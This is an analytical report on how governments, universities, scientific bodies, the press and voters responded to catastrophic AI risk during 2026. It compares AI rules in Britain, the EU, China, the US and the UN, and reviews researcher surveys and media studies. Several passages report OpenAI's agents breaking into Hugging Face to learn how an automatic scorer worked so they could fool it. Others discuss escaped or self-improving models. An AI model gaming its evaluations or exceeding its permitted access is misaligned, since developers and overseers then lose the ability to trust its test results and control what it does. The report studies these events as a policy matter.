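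Burnham responded by calling for international agreement on four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

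Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The guardrails set no required level of safety for models and no consequences for developers that fall short. The United States belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or insist on vague wording. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

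At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and another £500 million for a package that includes frontier model testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. He promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not announce one on frontier AI. AISI, a research organisation within a government department, has no statutory power to inspect a company or block a model. It will soon publish draft standards, but these will be voluntary. A technology executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* suggested Britain could make transparency a condition of operating there. That would give AISI access that companies could not easily withdraw.

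### The European Union and China

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the largest models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far more than the maximum fine in California.

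But the EU has relaxed other parts of the act. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so the postponement has little direct effect on catastrophic risk. However, it shows that European governments will delay AI rules when complying looks expensive, and the rules on general-purpose models could come under the same pressure.

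China has had binding rules for longer. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services that are offered to the public and can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The rules also govern what chatbots may say, and China's internet regulator enforces them. In 2025 the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules.

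This shows that a state can regulate AI companies firmly without stopping them from competing. But the measures don't apply to models that a developer has not offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous system inside a laboratory. Success at stopping chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects also doesn't show that a government can judge whether a model would escape control.

China's stated position is more favourable to international cooperation than Trump's. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and President Xi has said that AI must remain under human control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing split between the two countries over how the world should govern AI. The two countries' new dialogue on AI has not yet ended that split.

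### The United Nations

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's account of the week, reports a warning from a UN-backed scientific panel that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face breach. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

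Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, then briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Several heads of state also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

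The UN has no laboratory to test AI models and no power to stop them. The 22 countries can say what they want, but the two countries that lead in frontier AI do not need their permission to train a model. The 22 do have some influence as markets. The EU has already used this kind of influence, and Aguirre wants every country to shut companies out of its market if they do not meet basic safety requirements.

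### How the governments compare

These are rough judgements as of early December 2026, and they leave out secret work by military and intelligence agencies.

| | Stated concern | Capacity to test | Binding safety rules for frontier models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Divided between president and Congress | Small | None specific to frontier models | General legal powers; uneven on chips |
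| US states | High in some | Little of their own | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 | Fines in California are low |
| United Kingdom | High | Strong | None | None |
| European Union | High among some leaders | Legal right to evaluate models | Yes | Strong powers, four months old |
| China | Substantial | Hard to judge from outside | Yes, for public services | Active, mostly on content |
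| United Nations | High | Scientific panel only | None | None |

The parts of a good response exist but are split between governments. The United States has most of the leading developers, Britain has the testers and the EU has the legal powers. Cooperation could partly combine these strengths. AISI could share its expertise with the Commission, for example, and Burnham has offered it to other countries. But when a developer keeps a model inside an American laboratory, Britain and the EU can do little without the US government's help.

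### Two calendars

80,000 Hours cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research and development as soon as 2027. AISI also thinks a speed-up is possible that year, but is quite uncertain. The steps governments have planned so far are slow compared with that timeline.

| Date | Step | Will it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Auditors and internal teams under the American accord | No |
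| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Internal standards under the accord | No |
| About 1 February 2027 | Report of the Super Intelligence Force | No |
| About 3 April 2027 | Rules under the Kill Switch Act, if it became law on 3 January | Yes |
| November 2027 | G20 summit on the Manchester Compact | Probably not |
| December 2027 | First postponed EU duties on high-risk AI | Yes, but mostly for other dangers |

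AISI found that by February 2026 the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in less than five months, whereas it had previously taken eight. If it kept doubling every five months, AI could complete tasks about five times as long by the Manchester summit as it could when Burnham announced the summit. The officials who write the compact will therefore need to plan for models much more capable than the ones they can test today.

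If transformative AI arrives a few years later than forecast, this timetable looks much better. A strong American law passed in 2029, after the next presidential election, could still come in time. But a government that waits is relying on those extra years, and nobody can be sure of having them.

### Preparing for a crisis

Governments could reduce their dependence on forecasts by preparing to act quickly when something goes wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that they may otherwise recognise new threats, including from weapons and cyberattacks, too late to defend themselves or coordinate with other countries. It also warns that stolen or escaped models could keep improving themselves. The paper argues that safety and security measures should be in place by the time AI agents have strong research and engineering abilities.

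This is a better deadline than a calendar date because it moves if progress speeds up or slows down. But it is hard to use unless governments know what developers' internal models can do. AISI has some of this information because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share it. A company close to the threshold would have a commercial reason to share less.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recommend planning around what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever its cause. For an AI emergency, that would include hearing about an incident quickly, reaching someone able to stop the system, having the authority to order them to stop it, and checking that the order worked. The proposed American rules are weak on speed because they would allow 15 days for reporting. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of the tests resuming in July, so two such attacks could finish before anyone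 had to tell the government.

Britain's cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is much closer to the speed AI agents work at. But as drafted, it would not cover government services. In late November, the Department for Work and Pensions had to take some services offline after an attack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. The government then ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to consider extending the bill to departments. As with Covid-19, officials found gaps in the planning only after something had gone wrong.

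AISI's warning about 2027 falls within the two-year limit that Britain's official risk assessment sets for emerging risks, so planners can no longer set the danger aside as too distant. In Congress, a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members plans to investigate incidents as they happen and advise colleagues on how to respond. The caucus will have no power to stop the next breach, but it could help legislators understand it.

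### Learning from a low base

Governments' best defence is that they started with almost nothing and are learning fast. AISI did not exist before 2023, and three years later its directors can give a prime minister private data on how much of the research at two leading companies AI has taken over. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July. Within five months of the Hugging Face breach, American legislators had proposed a shutdown power, the president, who had called the danger a hoax, had signed an accord on auditing, and the Security Council had heard from three company heads. By comparison, governments took 13 years to agree the Montreal Protocol after scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

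Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. She points to new state laws and a more engaged public. Voluntary measures can also lead to binding ones. If six companies have auditors by January, Congress will find it easier to require audits, because it can see what they cost and the companies will find it harder to claim that they are impossible.

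However, governments' responses have also got worse in some ways. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had seven themes, and only one was secure and trusted AI, according to MeriTalk. The United States, China and Russia all signed it, perhaps because it committed them to so little. Between the two summits, Trump dismantled his predecessor's AI policies and tried to discourage state laws. The EU was still relaxing its timetable in July 2026.

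The rapid progress since then looks more like a reaction to one summer's events than the result of steady learning. If another year passes without a serious incident, attention could fade again, as it did after Bletchley. Governments have so far produced more speeches than laws and budgets, which are harder to reverse.

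## Do universities and scientific bodies treat the risk as serious?

Muehlhauser's 2013 argument for hope assumes that leaders can find the best expert opinion by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. For AI, that rule doesn't give a clear answer, because prizewinners disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, thinks intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and Yoshua Bengio agrees. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with both of them, puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. A minister who can't judge the technical arguments has to consider what the rest of the field thinks.

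### What AI researchers believe

Three surveys have asked AI researchers about the danger in different ways. The research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller one, which also asked researchers how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety.

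| Survey | Date | People invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 1,580 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6%, counting unfinished surveys |
| Field | By February 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference | 111 | About 10% |

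AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round.) The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median may have doubled partly because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so slightly more low answers would have brought the combined median below 10%.

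Researchers who take the danger seriously don't necessarily want AI progress to slow. In the same survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% if it progressed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current speed. Respondents agreed more about AI safety research, and 72% wanted more of it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates concern. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The sample may also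 be missing people from the frontier developers, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3% of the answers, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Most of the researchers (87%) thought AI's overall benefits at least balanced its risks.

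This survey shows that catastrophe isn't what most AI researchers think of first. The headline on Responsible AI UK's summary of it, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, goes too far in answering "Our survey suggests not". A person can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about a harm that is almost certain. Another 4% of the answers were about alignment and control, and some of those about malicious use could have been about engineered viruses.

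All three surveys were conducted before the Hugging Face breach. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026 and found that 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while another 33% thought it somewhat plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The poll is too small to show whether the breach changed anyone's mind.

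Even a perfect survey would only show leaders what researchers think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check whether the outcomes they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

### Whether researchers know the arguments

A researcher can give AI Impacts a probability of extinction without having read any of the arguments for it. Field's survey is more informative about whether researchers know those arguments, because he asked how familiar they were with specific concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58%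 knew at most the name of "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

People who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

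Field's data give that explanation only modest support. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that explaining the arguments would be enough to persuade sceptics.

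In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned is easy, and may not affect what any of them works on.

### How much research is about safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the latest detailed count, covering 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to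 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300.

*Brainrot* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at about 12%, or more than 2,000 papers, at a similar but smaller set of conferences. It uses a broader definition, and its largest safety topic is "information hazards", roughly the harm a model can do through what it reveals. The share of research aimed at preventing a catastrophe must be smaller than either figure. Both figures also leave out unpublished company research and count minor and major papers equally.

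Growth this fast is evidence that academics don't ignore the subject, but the share is low for a field in which most people say they want more safety research. Researchers who want the work done may still prefer that someone else do it, especially if another topic is better for their careers.

### What an academic career rewards

Researchers need to publish regularly, and a paper is easier to finish and defend if it reports a number. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which are scores that software calculates. A team can measure within weeks how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Measuring whether a much more capable system would still accept being switched off is harder, so a young researcher takes a bigger risk by choosing that question.

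Relying on automated scores is also a particular problem for safety research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Researchers who depend on such scores need someone else to check their results, but checking seldom helps a researcher's career. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten safety papers, none of which had independent verification. The sample was small and only one person judged the papers, so the true share with verification could easily be as high as a quarter.

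Catastrophic AI risk involves computer science, economics, law, philosophy and military strategy, but university departments usually hire and promote people for work in their own subject. Even the researchers closest to the risk work in separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that only 9.5% used terms from both AI safety and AI ethics.

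Academic AI research also depends on industry. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research was becoming "rapidly privatised" while their survey was open. Few university departments could raise enough money to train a frontier model for one experiment, so academics who want to study the most capable models need a company's permission, and often its computers. They may hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw both. This dependence doesn't always discourage research on catastrophic risk, because some of the same companies fund safety research and their leaders talk about the danger. It probably has more effect on which questions academics can study, since a company is unlikely to help outsiders prove that it shouldn't build its next model.

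### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became the best-known university centre for research on human extinction and advanced AI. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. According to the statement, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, wrote in its final report that it shared some of the blame, because it had misjudged how its messages would come across elsewhere in the university and hadn't done enough to build a stable relationship with the faculty.

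The university gave a much shorter account. It thanked the institute for an important contribution, and said it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute as part of that process. It expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working in the field.

Neither account of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure mentions Oxford considering AI risk unimportant, so the closure is poor evidence that it did. The closure is better evidence that a subject can suffer when it has no department of its own, since a philosophy faculty had to manage a fast-moving group that included people from several sciences. The institute says the faculty forbade it to raise money, so a lack of willing donors doesn't explain the closure either. Much of this work now happens at independent nonprofits, which can hire quickly but may have less influence on governments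 that look to universities for expert opinion.

### Warnings from scientific bodies

While Oxford was closing its institute, governments were paying for a large scientific assessment of the same risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, is AI's closest equivalent to the UN climate panel's reports. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the edition published in February 2026. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which leaders may choose measures that turn out to be useless if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof.

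The report reviews evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies. This makes it easier for governments with different aims to accept, but it also lets them praise the science and do very little. Emissions, for example, kept rising after scientists reached a consensus on climate change.

Despite their countries' rivalry, scientists from the United States and China have also agreed on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws its research proposals partly from the international report, and its steering committee includes Bengio, Stuart Russell and prominent Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Neither government has promised to pay for the research.

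Hinton and Bengio were also among the more than 20 researchers who wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round is faster than the last. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports tentative extrapolations that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

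Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each round speeds up the next. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months to build and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before (these numbers are invented). Ten generations would then take about 27 months, instead of 60 at a constant speed. If each generation took 10% longer than the one before because the easy discoveries had run out, ten would take about 96 months. The paper cites research on possible limits, including a study of whether developers will run out of human-written text to train on.

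Official warnings of this kind can reach leaders much faster than surveys. AI Impacts published its latest survey results 21 months after collecting them, when the models its respondents knew were long out of date.

### Academics who think catastrophe gets too much attention

Some scholars object that this attention is misplaced. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, without showing that this was possible. Few looked at who owns the infrastructure, how companies use their power or how people might respond. Bareis and colleagues argue that existential scenarios can't be proved or disproved, so researchers should examine the assumptions that make them seem plausible. They also fear that dramatic scenarios take money and political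 attention away from harms AI already causes.

Silva's objection is about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. AI systems have already harmed Black people, for example when a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in the count mention race. Most developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination either, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover some kinds of discrimination. Silva thinks a field that claims to protect humanity has a narrow idea of who that includes if it leaves out such harms.

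O'Donovan and colleagues also want policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks and more on those that already worry the public. They interpret their results as a sign that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology".

These critics are right that a vivid story about extinction isn't evidence for it, and that much of the early literature was weak. Their claim that attention to catastrophe crowds out other problems has less support. Silva shows that safety papers overtook ethics papers, but the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so one field could grow without taking anything from the other. Bareis and colleagues also searched for their papers in September 2024, before the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company without needing to be conscious.

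Yet the breach also supports the critics' view of AI. To explain it, investigators had to examine how OpenAI ran its tests, what its training rewarded and who controlled the records, so they were studying the company as much as the machine. Laws that gave outsiders access to those records would help both people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction. The two groups compete more directly for money. If the American government's small testing centre spends its budget testing whether models can help make a virus, it can't also pay to test how they treat Black patients.

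## Do the press and public opinion push leaders to act?

Politicians can ignore a scientific report more easily than they can ignore angry voters, but the anger may fade before anyone passes a law. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans seldom pay close attention to any domestic problem for long, even when it is very important and remains unsolved.

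### How attention rises and falls

Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

1. **Before the alarm.** The problem exists and worries some experts, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and sacrifice, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
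4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others get bored. A newer issue takes over.
5. **Afterwards.** Interest revives from time to time. Agencies and programmes created at the peak usually survive and keep doing some good.

If public concern about AI follows the cycle, the alarm of summer 2026 will weaken once people learn the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as delayed medicines or lower share prices.

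Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. The risk from AI partly meets the first condition, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone, but none has happened yet. It meets the second, because millions of people use AI and some have become rich from it. It does not meet the third, because new models and incidents keep making news.

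*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of American government organisations, and found that the activity peaked when concern was greatest or just afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, institutions that haven't been created by the time interest fades may not be created until concern rises again. Britain's AISI, which was set up in the year of the Bletchley summit, has outlasted the publicity around it, which supports Downs's point that institutions can survive a loss of public interest.

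### What the press covers

News coverage of AI risk has mostly focused on harms other than catastrophe. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used an AI model to identify the harms described in 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. Of the six categories of risk they compared, societal risks were the most common, existential risks ranked fifth, and environmental risks ranked last.

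*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period, using a different set of categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks dominated the coverage. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about those risks and right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. A law against AI-assisted attacks might therefore appeal to readers on the right who had heard little about AI and inequality.

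Neither study covers 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face and company heads asked for a slowdown, so catastrophe probably ranks higher now. The researchers also couldn't collect most paywalled articles. Officials and executives read many of the newspapers that charge for access, so the studies reflect what the public could read for free better than what elites read.

Reporters need something new to report, so they tend to cover catastrophic risk when there is an event such as a resignation or a break-in, and not when the danger is the same as it was last week, however large it is.

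Journalists also depend on AI companies for information, because those companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models. Allaham and colleagues value journalists because they are independent of AI developers and can find harms that developers would rather not discuss, and give the Dutch child benefit scandal as an example. Reporters could interview the victims of that scandal, which isn't possible for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

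One weekend in November 2026 illustrates this dependence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI, apparently in response to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the warning and the replies from members of Congress. It also quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian said it was long past time for the debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry".

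Journalists may also be tempted to present a technical question as a quarrel between two camps. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public discussion of risk, reports that the editors of Nature told people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a Washington Post article quoted critics who said that claims of existential risk sounded more like religion than research. Readers of such a piece learn who dislikes whom, but not what evidence would show that a model is dangerous. They may also conclude that worrying about one kind of harm means neglecting the other.

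### Whether stories about extinction distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that belief in three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants in the February and June experiments were all American, while those in May were half American and half British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed between groups in content but not in tone.

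Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. "Clear" means the effect remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
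|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (clear) | Not measured | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (clear) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (clear) | Not measured | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (unclear) |
| Immediate harms are likely | Not measured | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (unclear) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (unclear) |
| Immediate harms would matter | Not measured | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (just short of clear) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (unclear) |

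The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but mostly did not change their worry about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction. It did not appear in the larger June experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

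These results are good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they are much weaker evidence about institutions, because the experiments did not examine what regulators focus on or what funders pay for.

### A resignation and what followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says the post drew more than 125 million views, though one person can account for several views.

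Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right, although companies usually play down a former employee's accusations. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

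The next day, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on senators to meet about the danger. The article also explained how leaders could slow development, regulate it or restrict what models can access. Dario Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development on 12 September. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed.

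Coxon's resignation may have had less effect than Rob Wiblin suggests when he gives it much of the credit for Congress's interest. Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, and Scribner listed a permanent ban on superintelligence among the ideas Congress was already considering. In Kingdon's terms, the resignation drew attention to a problem for which some legislators already had a solution.

Coxon was believable partly because he gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before he would have owned any. But he offered little new evidence about the models. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what would happen as the pressure increased. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. The public learned that people who build these systems are afraid of them, which matters a good deal if, as Coxon said,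 executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

### What voters want, and how much they want it

80,000 Hours cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was moving too fast and 2% said it was moving too slowly. Four in five wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, including almost 80% of Republicans. But saying this to a pollster requires no sacrifice, and the third stage of Downs's cycle begins when people see what they would have to give up.

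The November elections seemed to confirm that voters cared. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of respondents to NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% would oppose a new one in their community. Lau and colleagues thought voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate on AI policy.

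Opposition to data centres shouldn't be read as a mandate to prevent an AI catastrophe. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and let them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and some of them had reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. Brendan Steinhauser also thinks that data centres symbolise people's fear of losing their jobs.

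The two kinds of worry overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. One person in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. But a politician can satisfy most of these voters by promising to block a data centre, without doing anything about dangerous models.

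Campaigners have a reason to talk about jobs rather than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the events of 2026, and Coxon's post shows that a warning of extinction can now reach a huge audience. But if campaigners win support by talking about jobs, legislators will reasonably conclude that voters want a law about jobs.

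People can also support a rule without basing their vote on it, as they have with the environment. In the presidential elections of 1984, 1988 and 1992, only 4%, 10% and 5% of American voters said the environment was the most important issue in their choice, according to the research institute Resources for the Future. AI may be in a similar position. Wiblin judged it perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash in November. NBC's question about the country's most important problems can't show how much AI mattered to voters, because the six answers listed in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, led by the economy at 39%, add up to 100% and don't include AI.

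An issue can worry a candidate even if most voters care more about other things. Suppose 5% of voters choose a candidate based on AI alone, and four-fifths of them back the same one. That candidate gains 4% of the vote from them and the opponent gains 1%, a difference of 3 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race.

### Whether the attention will last

Downs said that the stages vary in length, so no particular number of months would prove him wrong. In early December 2026, less than five months after the Hugging Face breach, interest was still high. In November, Geoffrey Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction.

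Over a longer period, AI doesn't fit the cycle well. Attention rose in 2023, when leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction and governments met at Bletchley, then declined. Downs expected an issue that had been through the cycle to return only in "spasmodic recurrences of interest", but attention to AI returned much more strongly in 2026. A likely reason is that AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so people have had less chance to get bored with it. Downs was describing problems that stayed much the same while public interest rose and fell.

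Even if public interest fades, support for rules may last. After the first wave of concern about pollution, the subject largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, but polls over the following decade showed that support for environmental protection lasted, according to Resources for the Future. Such support helps governments defend existing laws more than it helps campaigners pass new ones.

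### What the pressure produces

Public pressure can change a politician's behaviour, but someone may have to check that promises are kept. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as the backlash grew, he said Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, which went against the position of a president from his own party. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system that was issuing them.

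The promise also had little to do with catastrophic risk. A company that can't build a data centre in one state can build it in another, or abroad. A ban on data centres also doesn't require anyone to test a model or report that one has escaped. Local bans would slow frontier AI only if so many places refused data centres that computing power ran short, and then safety researchers would have less of it too.

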